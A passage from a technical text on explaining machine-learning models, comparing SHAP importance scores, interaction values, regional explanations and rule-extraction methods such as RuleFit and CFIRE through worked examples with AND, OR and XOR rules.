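The earlier example of two identical columns showed that observational SHAP can credit a feature that the function never uses. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain of variables to explain the general problem. $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome $Y$ is $X_3$ plus noise. $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing to a prediction of $Y$.

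Zheng and Raskutti apply the Shapley formula to predictive value, measured as the variance of $Y$ that a set of features explains. $X_1$ alone explains 1 unit, $X_2$ explains 2 and $X_3$ explains 3. $X_1$ adds 1 when it comes first, in two of the six possible orders, and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 2/6. Likewise, $X_2$ gets 5/6 and $X_3$ gets 11/6. $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore get nearly 40% of the credit, even though they are redundant once $X_3$ is included.

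These are not SHAP values of a model's outputs, but a similar calculation works for those. Suppose the model's output is $X_3$, the best possible predictor of $Y$, and all the variables are normally distributed.

| Feature | Shapley share of predictive value | Smallest contribution in any order | Mean absolute SHAP value, observational | Mean absolute SHAP value, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
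| $X_1$ | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.83 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1.83 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.38 |

The column of smallest contributions follows Zheng and Raskutti's proposal to replace the Shapley average with the minimum, so a feature counts only if it adds something in every order in which features can be added. This works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. An exclusive-or rule with independent, evenly split inputs breaks that condition. Neither input predicts anything alone, so both have a minimum of 0 even though the outcome depends entirely on the pair. Zheng and Raskutti assume that such exact coincidences don't occur, but an analyst looking for an unknown rule can't make that assumption.

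Whether a redundant feature should get credit depends on what the score is for. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that a feature with no information of its own should get 0. In their example, the outcome depends only on one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among its features by the Shapley formula, gives the second feature a clearly positive score. The theoretical value of that score is 18% of the total. A scientist looking for causes might waste an experiment on the second feature.

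But Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that other users may want such credit. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information about its price, and either is useful if the only goal is prediction.

Low scores need the same care. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats fairness criteria as different definitions of what it means for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. An interventional score of 0 for the column "sex", calculated over the extended support, shows that the model ignores that column. It doesn't establish demographic parity, because occupation or working hours may carry much of the same information.

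### How well scores recover known importance

In the chain, the right answer follows from the way the data arose. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, used the same idea in a large simulation study published in November. They define several kinds of importance and show with a small example how far these can differ. The outcome is the product of two independent features, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a third feature $Q$ is a proxy that has a correlation of $\rho$ with $Z$. At $\rho = 0.9$, their definitions give:

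| Feature | Predictive value alone | Extra value after all the others | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| $Q$ (proxy) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The proxy has no direct role in the outcome, yet its Shapley share is more than half of $Z$'s. A method that reports this share is working correctly, because the share is the correct value of the quantity the method estimates.

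Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated data with four types of feature. Signals help determine the outcome, and null features are unrelated to it. Redundant features come in correlated pairs, and the average of each pair helps determine the outcome. Proxies are correlated with a signal but do not help determine the outcome themselves. The researchers simulated 48 scenarios 50 times each, combining four types of relationship (linear, threshold, smoothly nonlinear and pure interaction) with 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 features, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

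The comparison covered six kinds of model. Two were tabular foundation models, which make predictions from a table of labelled examples without further training. Three used boosted decision trees, and the last was an elastic net, a form of linear regression. Each model was scored by matching methods: refitting with one feature alone, refitting with one feature left out, and SAGE.

The researchers tested whether the top-ranked features were those that truly enter the outcome. They took as many features from the top of each ranking as there were true ones and calculated the fraction that were correct. When they left out one feature at a time, this fraction averaged about 0.94 to 0.99 for the foundation models and boosted trees on linear and threshold relationships, but only 0.79 to 0.83 on pure interactions. These results somewhat overstate how well the rankings would work in practice, because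 a real analyst doesn't know how many features to take.

Ranking the features correctly was harder. For smoothly nonlinear relationships, the rank correlation between SAGE scores and the true Shapley shares was 0.80 and 0.81 for the two foundation models and 0.79 to 0.82 for the boosted trees. These figures exclude the null features, whose scores of about 0 would raise the correlation. They come only from the scenarios with 10 features, because SAGE was too slow for 50.

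SAGE measures predictive performance, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a chart of mean absolute SHAP values. But they suggest that under good conditions, with a well-fitted model and a known target, an analyst can expect a Shapley-based ranking to identify most of the right features and put them in roughly the right order.

SAGE rankings were much less accurate when the model fit the data poorly. The elastic net cannot represent a product of two features, and on pure interactions its ranking identified only 36% of the true features, compared with 92% to 96% for the foundation models and two of the boosted-tree models. On linear relationships, the elastic net predicted better than any other model.

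## What a ranking leaves out of a rule

Even when a model fits well and its SHAP scores are correct, many different rules can produce the same ranking. A model with two features is enough to show this.

### Four rules with the same bar chart

Let A stand for "commonality at most 0.4" and B for "positivity at least 0.6". As before, the two conditions are independent and each holds for half of the topics. One model could write a long explanation (output 1) when both conditions hold (AND), a second when at least one holds (OR), and a third when exactly one holds (XOR, or exclusive or). A fourth could vary the length gradually, with an output equal to the average of A and B, counting a true condition as 1 and a false one as 0.

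| Function | Output if both, one or neither condition holds | Mean absolute SHAP value | Upper-bound score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores apply to both features and use average background data. The usual bar chart is the same for all four functions. The upper-bound score and the maximum distinguish the first two functions from the last two, but not the functions within each pair.

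The SHAP values behind the scores do differ. These are the values for A:

| Function | Both hold | Only A holds | Only B holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| OR | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| XOR | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The AND row repeats the earlier hand calculation. An example in the SHAP documentation trains small decision trees on AND, OR and XOR, and gets the same values for the rows where both conditions hold and where neither does.

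AND and OR have the same four SHAP values in a different order, so any summary of the column is the same for both, even one that keeps the signs. This is because swapping every "true" and "false" in AND gives OR, whose output is 0 only when A and B are both false.

The exact tie depends on each condition holding for half of the topics. If each held for a fifth of them, the mean absolute value would be 0.064 for AND and 0.256 for OR. But an AND rule that added 4 to the output instead of 1 would also score 0.256, so the bar's length still wouldn't identify the rule.

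### What colour adds to a beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot distinguishes the average from XOR because it positions each row's dot by SHAP value and colours it by the feature's value. For the average, all the dots where A is true are at 0.25 and the others are at −0.25. For XOR, both positions contain both colours, because A raises the output when B is false and lowers it when B is true.

AND and OR still look identical. In both plots, the dots where A is true are at 0.125 and 0.375, and the dots where it is false are at −0.125 and −0.375. The model's average output is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR, which would distinguish them, but a bar chart of importance scores does not include it.

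Mixed colours on a beeswarm plot don't prove that two features interact, because a rule on one feature can also produce them. Sovrano's readability rule uses only interdisciplinarity and applies when it is 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0. Suppose all five levels are equally common and the rule adds 1 to the output when it applies. The SHAP value is then 0.4 at those three levels and −0.6 at the other two. The threshold "interdisciplinarity at least 0.6" also covers three of the five levels, so it produces the same SHAP values in the same proportions. Any summary of the SHAP column is therefore the same for both rules. On a beeswarm plot, the threshold separates high ratings from low ones, while Sovrano's rule mixes them much as XOR does.

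### How interaction values separate AND from OR

An interaction value measures how far the effect of one feature depends on another. With two features, it is

$$I_{AB}(x) = f(x) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction between A and B is the change in expected output from revealing A when B is already known, minus the change from revealing A first. For AND, when both conditions hold, it is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25$. The table also gives the second of these changes, which is A's main effect.

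| Function | Average output | Main effect of A when both hold | Interaction when both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| XOR | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The interaction is different for all four. It is positive for AND because A matters more once B holds, and negative for OR because A then adds nothing. B has the same main effect as A, so the values in each row, with the main effect counted twice, add up to the output when both conditions hold. For OR, this is $0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 = 1$.

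With more features, the difference also depends on which others are already known, so Lundberg and colleagues average it over all sets $S$ that contain neither feature:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\left[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\right].$$

The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between the two features, so the AND interaction of 0.25 appears in a table as two values of 0.125, one for A with B and one for B with A. Subtracting one of these values from A's SHAP value gives A's main effect, $0.375 - 0.125 = 0.25$.

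Other sources do not split the value. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, do not divide it by 2, and *sv_interaction*, a plotting function for R, doubles the stored values before drawing them. Interaction values from two tools can therefore differ by a factor of two, so it helps to check the convention before comparing them.

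Another worked example in the SHAP documentation uses features that are 0.5 or −0.5 with equal frequency. The output is $2x_1 - 3x_2$, and a second version adds the interaction $2x_2x_3$. Without the interaction, every SHAP value of $x_2$ is 1.5 in size. With it, half are 1.25 and half are 1.75, so the mean absolute value is still 1.5. The bar for $x_2$ stays the same length, although the effect of $x_2$ now depends on $x_3$.

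Averaging can hide interactions too. The bar version of *sv_interaction* shows mean absolute interaction values, which are 0.25 for both AND and OR. The H-statistic, an older measure described in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), also doesn't distinguish AND from OR. It is the fraction of the variation in a pair's joint effect that the two features' separate effects do not explain, which is one third for AND and OR, 1 for XOR and 0 for the average.

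Interactions among three features cause a different problem. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three independent conditions hold, and 0 otherwise, with each condition true half the time. Knowing whether one or two of the conditions hold does not change the expected output, so the rule has no main effects or pairwise interactions. Yet when all three hold, the SHAP interaction formula gives each pair a total interaction of 0.25 and each feature a main effect of −0.083. These values add up to the correct total, but they divide the three-way interaction among main effects and pairwise interactions that the rule doesn't have.

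*How do features act in an individual prediction?* argues that strength and sign are not enough to describe how features work together. It proposes a classification that also identifies substitution (one feature can replace another, as in OR), gating (one feature switches another on, as in AND) and reversal (one feature changes the direction of another's effect, as in XOR).

### Finding thresholds with dependence plots

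So far, the thresholds have been given. An analyst who has only the numerical ratings must also find where each condition begins, which side of the threshold satisfies it, and whether it covers one interval or several.

A SHAP dependence plot can show all of these. It has one dot per row, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. A second feature usually sets the colour. *Understanding binary classifier model structure based on Shapley feature interaction patterns* works out the plots for rules on two independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The conditions are that the first is above 0.8 and the second is above 0.4. Its formulas give these SHAP values for the first feature:

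| Rule | Second feature | First feature at most 0.8 | First feature above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | at most 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| AND | above 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| OR | at most 0.4 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| OR | above 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

All four sets of dots jump upwards at 0.8, which shows the threshold and its direction. The colours show how the conditions combine. Under AND, the jump is larger when the second condition holds (0.80 against 0.30), and under OR, it is larger when that condition fails (0.70 against 0.20).

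A rule that requires the sum of the features to exceed a threshold produces slopes instead of steps. These patterns remained recognisable in random forests trained on noisy data. With ratings spaced 0.2 apart, however, a plot can only show that a threshold lies between two levels, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

Dependence plots also distinguish the disconnected interdisciplinarity rule from XOR. The disconnected rule gives a zigzag with a single SHAP value at each level, because no other feature matters. XOR gives two SHAP values at each value of A, depending on B. This vertical spread is a sign of interaction, at least when the SHAP values are exact and the features are independent.

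In their model of 20-year mortality, Lundberg and colleagues found such a spread for systolic blood pressure. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. Removing all the interactions left little vertical spread, and most of the removed spread came from the interaction with age. They could find this pattern because the plot kept each person's dot separate, whereas a bar for blood pressure would have combined the young and the old.

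The vertical gaps between dots in these plots can differ from the changes in the model's output. Under AND, switching A from false to true changes the output by 0 when B is false and by 1 when B is true. The corresponding gaps are 0.25 and 0.75, because each SHAP value also averages over cases where B is unknown.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) found the same problem on a standard test function. SHAP plots revealed an interaction between two inputs but did not make clear that changing either one had little effect when both were small. Individual conditional expectation curves, which plot the model's output for one row as a single input changes, show this directly. For AND, the curves for A would be flat in rows where B is false and rise by 1 in rows where B is true.

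### Explaining one region at a time

A rule also specifies which inputs it covers. *VINE* (2019) describes regional explanations as exceptions to a model's global behaviour. An algorithm finds a group of inputs that the model treats similarly, then describes what they have in common. Later methods divide all the inputs into regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) chooses the regions so that features interact as little as possible within each one. An earlier method, REPID, also reduced interactions but needed a separate set of regions for each feature.

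In the four-function example, splitting the data on B removes the interaction completely. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a general recipe for the next step, which is to restrict the background data to the same region as the rows being explained. A's mean absolute SHAP values are then:

| Function | Region where B is false | Region where B is true |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.50 | 0 |
| XOR | 0.50 | 0.50 |
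| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four functions now have different scores. But a model that copied A would have the same scores as XOR, because the mean absolute value doesn't show that A's effect changes direction between the regions.

Restricting the background is essential, because merely grouping the existing SHAP values by B would still give A a score of 0.125 under AND in the region where A does nothing. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) makes this criticism of SHAP in general. One of its models adds two features when a switch variable is at most 0 and a different two when it is above 0. SHAP credits all four features in every region because it includes cases where the switch is unknown.

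Their alternative, R-LOCO, fits one predictor on all the features and, for each feature, another predictor without it. For every row, it records how much the error increases without each feature. It then groups rows with similar increases and averages the increases within each group.

Amoukou and Brunel tested whether the top-ranked features were those active in each row's region. On the switch model, R-LOCO identified 97% of the active features and SHAP only 41%. The SHAP figure looks too low. In this model, a feature's exact SHAP value is 0.75 times the feature's value if it is active and 0.25 times if it is inactive. With feature values spread evenly between −1 and 1, ranking by absolute SHAP value should identify about 80% of the active features. SHAP does credit inactive features, but the experiment probably exaggerates how often they rank at the top as a result.

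Finding the right regions was harder when features interacted within them. On a model that multiplied pairs of features, R-LOCO's success rate fell to 67%, although it was 94% when the researchers supplied the true regions. R-LOCO can also miss a change of sign. If the output is $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ when it is negative, squared error increases by the same amount in both regions, so the method cannot separate them unless the analyst adds signed errors.

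On real diabetes data, R-LOCO's top features affected the model's accuracy more than those of any other method in the test. Grouping rows by their SHAP values worked no better than ordinary SHAP.

Amoukou and Brunel also trained a decision tree to predict which group each row belonged to. For the switch model, the tree first split on whether the switch variable was positive. Such a split describes a group of rows with a readable condition, which is close to a predicate.

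### Adding a direction to each feature

*φ-Table* keeps the ranking and adds a simple description of whether each feature raises or lowers the model's output. It fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, using the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. The table lists each feature's regression coefficient and confidence interval next to its SHAP score. It also reports fidelity, the share of variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces, and a stability score for how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows.

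For the four functions, the regression would give A a coefficient of 0.58 under both AND and OR, 0 under XOR and 0.71 for the average. Fidelity would be 0.67 for both AND and OR, 0 for XOR and 1 for the average. The zeros for XOR are useful because they indicate that an important feature has no overall direction. A reader still cannot tell from the straight line whether AND or OR produced it.

In a synthetic test with 100 repetitions, the table always gave the right sign for features with a real linear effect. But about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction, including features that mattered only through an interaction or a symmetric curve. The table wrongly assigned a strong direction to about 7% of the features that had none by construction.

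Results on real data varied:

| Dataset | Selected features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil noise | 100% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| California house prices | 88% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bicycle rentals | 64% | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The airfoil result shows why the table should include fidelity. Every selected feature had a clear direction, yet the regression left more than a third of the variation in the model's outputs unexplained. The California model had higher fidelity but much less stable coefficients, so neither fidelity nor coefficient stability can replace the other.

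A direction counts as clear here if the coefficient's confidence interval excludes zero. With enough rows, even a tiny coefficient passes this test, so the size of the coefficient matters too. The intervals also do not account for using SHAP to select the features from the same data.

### When the short ranking is enough

For some purposes, we don't need to tell the four functions apart. Someone deciding which ratings to collect only needs to know that A and B matter and the other nine do not, and the bar chart shows this correctly for all four.

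A ranking is also short. Eleven features have 11 scores but 55 pairs to examine for interactions. The mortality model's 79 features have 3,081 pairs, while its top ten have only 45, so the ranking is a practical way to decide which plots to draw first, provided the analyst also checks the maximum for rare effects. In Sovrano's study, the rule-extraction method RuleFit returned between 1,096 and 2,489 rules per model, too many to read comfortably without knowing which features matter.

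SHAP also does not require the analyst to decide in advance what form a rule may take. If a model applies a condition to the sum of two ratings, threshold rules can only approximate it in steps, as they do with slopes, whereas SHAP can score both ratings from the model's outputs alone.

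## Extracting explicit rules from a model

Rule extraction uses the same inputs and outputs as a SHAP calculation but returns if-then statements, with explicit thresholds and conditions joined by AND. Most extractors take their conditions from decision trees, because every path through a tree is a rule.

### Reading a surrogate tree path by path

The simplest procedure trains one decision tree as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the model. The surrogate learns from the model's predictions instead of the true labels, so mistakes that the model makes regularly should appear in the rules. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) formally describes this use of predictions in place of labels.

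Take the example model again, in which low commonality and high positivity together produce a long explanation. The tree tries every feature and every threshold halfway between neighbouring ratings, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest squared error. Splitting on commonality at 0.5 removes a third of the error, since every topic above that threshold gets a short explanation. (Positivity would do equally well, so the choice is arbitrary.) Within the low-commonality branch, a split on positivity at 0.5 separates long from short perfectly. The finished tree has three paths:

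- IF commonality > 0.5 THEN short
- IF commonality ≤ 0.5 AND positivity ≤ 0.5 THEN short
- IF commonality ≤ 0.5 AND positivity > 0.5 THEN long

The thresholds are 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, but they select the same topics because the ratings are spaced 0.2 apart. Each topic follows exactly one path, so the rules cover every topic and never overlap.

The weakness of this procedure is that it chooses one split at a time. If the model were XOR, half of the outputs would be 1 on each side of either threshold, so neither split would reduce the error. Chance variation in the data would then decide the first split, which might fall on an irrelevant feature. Every path below that split would include the irrelevant feature.

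Kozielski and colleagues build rules without a tree. Their algorithm adds whichever condition improves a rule most, then removes conditions that don't help. It sets aside the rows that the rule covers and starts again on the rest. When rules overlap, the algorithm predicts by a vote among them.

### How RuleFit selects rules

Friedman and Popescu's RuleFit collects rules from hundreds of small trees. It grows the trees by boosting, fitting each new one to a random part of the data to correct some of the earlier trees' error. The number of leaves varies randomly around a chosen average, so smaller trees supply simple rules and larger ones supply the rules with several conditions needed to capture interactions.

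Every node except the root then becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is 1 for the rows that reach the node. A tree with $t$ leaves gives $2(t-1)$ of these variables. The three-leaf tree above gives four: "commonality at most 0.5", "commonality above 0.5", and the two rules that add a condition on positivity.

Finally, RuleFit fits a linear regression on all the rules $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with a LASSO penalty:

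$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\Big(y_i,\ w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k(x_i)\Big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_k|.$$

When RuleFit is used to explain an existing model, $y_i$ is the model's output for row $i$. The function $L$ measures the error, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on each unit of coefficient. If moving a rule's coefficient away from 0 reduces the error by less than $\lambda$ per unit, the coefficient stays at exactly 0 and the rule drops out. RuleFit uses the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on rows held out from fitting. In Friedman and Popescu's simulations, 500 trees with six leaves each gave 5,000 rules, and the regression kept about 10% of them.

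The penalty is harder on rare rules. Suppose the model adds $a > 0$ to its output whenever a single rule fires, on a fraction $s$ of the rows. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the regression minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s(1-s)(a-w)^2 + \lambda|w|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \max\left(0,\ a - \frac{\lambda}{s(1-s)}\right).$$

The rule survives only if $a\,s(1-s)$ exceeds $\lambda$. A rule that fires on 1% of rows therefore needs an effect 25 times as large as one that fires on half of them. Rescaling all rules to the same variance would reduce this factor to 5. Friedman and Popescu deliberately kept the heavier penalty because a rare rule's coefficient depends on only a few rows and is therefore unreliable.

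If the rule has one condition, its feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of $2as(1-s)$ with average background data. The regression keeps the rule exactly when this value is above $2\lambda$. A rare trigger with a short bar in the SHAP chart is therefore likely to be missing from RuleFit's output too, and an analyst who uses one method to check the other could miss it with both.

RuleFit can also include the original features as linear terms, so that linear effects don't have to be approximated with rules. Friedman and Popescu simulated an outcome that depended linearly on 30 features and on five others through a nonlinear interaction. Combining rules and linear terms gave a lower error than using either alone.

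Later versions have improved the selection. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) compared a newer implementation with the original on four benchmark datasets and found that the newer one was more accurate and used fewer terms. In *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization*, Nalenz and Villani (2018) replaced the LASSO with a Bayesian method that shrinks weak effects heavily and leaves strong ones almost untouched. However, Spadaccini and colleagues point out that this method also shrinks rules more if they have many conditions or apply to very few or nearly all rows, so rare rules remain at a disadvantage.

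### RuleFit's importance score and SHAP values

Friedman and Popescu rank the surviving rules by

$$I = |w|\sqrt{s(1-s)},$$

where $w$ is the rule's coefficient and $s$ its support. Sovrano prints this with the square root over $s$ alone, as $|w|\sqrt{s}\,(1-s)$. The original must be the right version, because adding $w$ when a rule fires is the same, up to a constant, as subtracting $w$ when it does not. Friedman and Popescu's formula gives both descriptions the same importance. With the root over $s$ alone, a rule that fires on 1% of rows would score $0.099|w|$ and its opposite $0.010|w|$.

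For a model that consists of one rule with one condition, this importance equals the root mean square of the feature's SHAP values. With average background data, that was $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a trigger with effect $a$ and firing rate $p$, which is the same formula with different symbols. Both scores therefore give less weight to rare rules. A rule that fires on 1% of rows needs about five times the effect of a rule that fires on half of them to get the same score.

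If the rule has several conditions, its importance equals the root mean square of the sum of their SHAP values. In the example with commonality and positivity, this is 0.43. To score features, Friedman and Popescu divide each rule's importance equally among the features in that rule. SHAP can divide it unequally. For the conjunction whose conditions have firing rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the mean absolute SHAP values were $0.16a$ and $0.10a$, whereas RuleFit gives both features $0.15a$.

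Spadaccini and colleagues derived a formula for the exact interventional SHAP values of a rule. It amounts to comparing the explained row with one background row at a time. Let $m$ be the number of conditions that only the explained row meets, and $n$ the number that only the background row meets. If both rows fail the same condition, every feature gets 0. Otherwise the values are

$$w\,\frac{(m-1)!\,n!}{(m+n)!} \quad \text{for each of the } m, \qquad -w\,\frac{m!\,(n-1)!}{(m+n)!} \quad \text{for each of the } n.$$

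For a topic that meets both conditions, the four kinds of background row give commonality 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.375, as in the original hand calculation. SHAP values add up across rules, so the formula can rank the features of a whole RuleFit model. Kozielski and colleagues ask whether a surrogate that makes the same decisions as the original model also bases them on the same features. Comparing the two models' feature rankings would help to answer this.

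### Building rules from local attributions

CFIRE, a method for classifiers, uses SHAP values or other local attributions to decide which features may appear together in a rule. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, describe five steps, which it repeats for each class:

1. Collect the rows that the model assigns to the class.
2. For each row, list the features that receive more than 1% of the total absolute attribution.
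3. Find sets of features that appear together in at least 1% of these lists. Keep a set only if adding any other feature would reduce the number of matching rows.
4. For each set, draw the smallest box around the matching rows, with one interval per feature. If the box contains too many rows from other classes, use a small decision tree to cut it into smaller boxes.
5. Select boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most rows still uncovered.

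In the example model, only commonality and positivity have nonzero SHAP values. The box for long explanations runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in commonality and from 0.6 to 1.0 in positivity. It contains no short explanations, so it is already the right rule for long ones. The box for short explanations covers the full range of both features, so the tree has to cut out the region containing the long ones.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. They ran it with three attribution methods and kept the rules that agreed best with the network. CFIRE produced at least one rule per class and did better than chance for all but 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors, an older method that finds one high-precision rule per prediction, failed this test for 564 networks when limited to the same number of rules. Without that limit, it failed for 65 networks but used 2.2 times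 as many rules on average.

The rules' average F1 score for matching the networks ranged from 0.96 on a breast cancer dataset to 0.41 on a dataset where the networks were only 42% accurate. F1 combines precision (how often a rule is right when it applies) and recall (how many of the relevant rows it finds). On a wine dataset, precision was 0.85 but F1 was only 0.66, probably because many rows fell outside every box. CFIRE never extends a box beyond the data it has seen, which avoids applying rules to untested inputs but leaves some inputs without a rule.

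### Choosing rules with a logic solver

In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) select rules with answer set programming. The user writes facts, constraints and goals, and a solver searches for the combinations that best satisfy them. Here the facts are the paths of a trained tree ensemble and each path's length, support, accuracy, precision and recall. In the main experiments, the constraints removed, among others, rules with more than ten conditions or less than 2% support, and the goals were high accuracy and coverage.

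Changing what counts as a good rule set takes only a few lines of code. When Takemura and Inoue changed the objective from accuracy to precision on census data, the rules' precision rose from 30% to 90% of the original boosted-tree model's precision. But the search grows exponentially with the number of candidate rules, so the solver needs strict filters and a low limit on the size of the rule set.

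The resulting rule sets were tiny. The table compares them with RuleFit on random forests, a type of tree ensemble. Agreement is the share of cases where the rules and the forest give the same answer. F1 is calculated by taking the forest's "yes" answers as the truth.

| Dataset | Candidate rules | Rules chosen by the solver | Agreement | F1 | Rules kept by RuleFit | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
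| Adult (income) | 8,180 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 358 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 23,254 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 175 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Voting (party) | 2,555 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 301 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These are averages over five runs, and RuleFit's counts include linear terms. RuleFit reproduces the forests much better, but 358 terms are too many to take in at once. A single rule is easy to read but misses much of what the forest does.

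The voting result is worse than its F1 of 0.75 suggests. Precision was 0.60 and recall was 1.00, which means that the rule set answered "Democrat" in practically every case. This is probably because cases that match no rule get the most common class, which in this dataset is also "Democrat". The rule therefore had no effect on the answer.

### Judging a rule set

Fidelity is the first thing to check, since rules that don't reproduce the model can't explain it. Simple agreement is a poor measure when a behaviour is rare. If a trigger fires on 1% of inputs, a rule that never fires agrees with it 99% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem:

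$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ counts the rows where the extracted rule fires and the behaviour it should describe occurs, and $TN$ counts the rows where neither happens. $FP$ counts the rows where only the rule fires, and $FN$ those where only the behaviour occurs. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no columns, one for the rule and one for the behaviour. It is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 for an unrelated rule and −1 for an exact opposite. By convention, a rule that always or never fires scores 0.

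Suppose the true rule is "commonality at most 0.4 and positivity at least 0.6", and all 25 combinations of the two ratings are equally common.

| Extracted rule | Fires on | Agreement | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonality ≤ 0.4 AND positivity ≥ 0.6 | 24% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commonality ≤ 0.4 AND positivity ≥ 0.8 | 16% | 92% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Commonality ≤ 0.6 AND positivity ≥ 0.6 | 36% | 88% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
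| Commonality ≤ 0.4 | 40% | 84% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Never | 0% | 76% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Setting a threshold one level off lowers the MCC by about a quarter. Leaving out positivity lowers it only slightly more, so an MCC of around 0.7 could come from a nearly correct rule or from one that lacks a condition. The rule is therefore worth reading along with its score.

Anyone who reports coverage should define it, because the word has two meanings. Some authors use it for a rule's support, the share of all rows on which the rule fires. Kozielski and colleagues use it for the share of one class that the rule captures. The true rule in the table has a coverage of 24% in the first sense and 100% in the second. A report should also explain what happens to rows that no rule covers.

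The number of rules is a rough measure of readability, and the total number of conditions is also useful. RuleFit's terms for the Adult data had only about three conditions each, but over 1,100 conditions in total.

Stability is harder to summarise in one number. The obvious test is to repeat the extraction with different random seeds, samples or settings and check whether similar rules return. In an example from Müller and colleagues, CFIRE produced two rule sets for the same network, which predicted whether people would give blood. Each had an F1 of about 0.90, so an analyst could not use the scores to choose between them. With LIME's attributions, the rule for donors required a recent donation and a fairly large total amount given in the past. With Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, it required only a very large total.

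RuleFit is also unstable because it uses the same data to create and weight its rules. Spadaccini and colleagues note that when the rules come from a random forest, each tree has been trained on about 63% of the rows. The rules fit those rows well by design, and the regression then counts this fit as evidence. They instead created the rules from artificial outcomes with added noise, which made the estimated effects smoother and reduced false findings.

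### Different rules for the same rows

A rule can have a perfect MCC and still use the wrong feature. If the topics with a positivity of at least 0.6 were exactly those with a negativity of at most 0.4, a rule based on either feature would select the same topics. Further analysis of those topics could not distinguish the two rules. The analyst would need topics that meet only one of the two conditions, or would have to change one feature and run the model again.

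Gaps in the data affect thresholds in the same way. If no topic had a positivity of exactly 0.6, a tree would put the threshold halfway between 0.4 and 0.8. The rule "positivity above 0.6" would then be correct for every topic in the data but wrong for a new topic rated 0.6. Sovrano therefore scores extracted rules both by whether their conditions exactly match the planted ones and by the MCC between the rows that the extracted and planted rules select.

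### Too many rules

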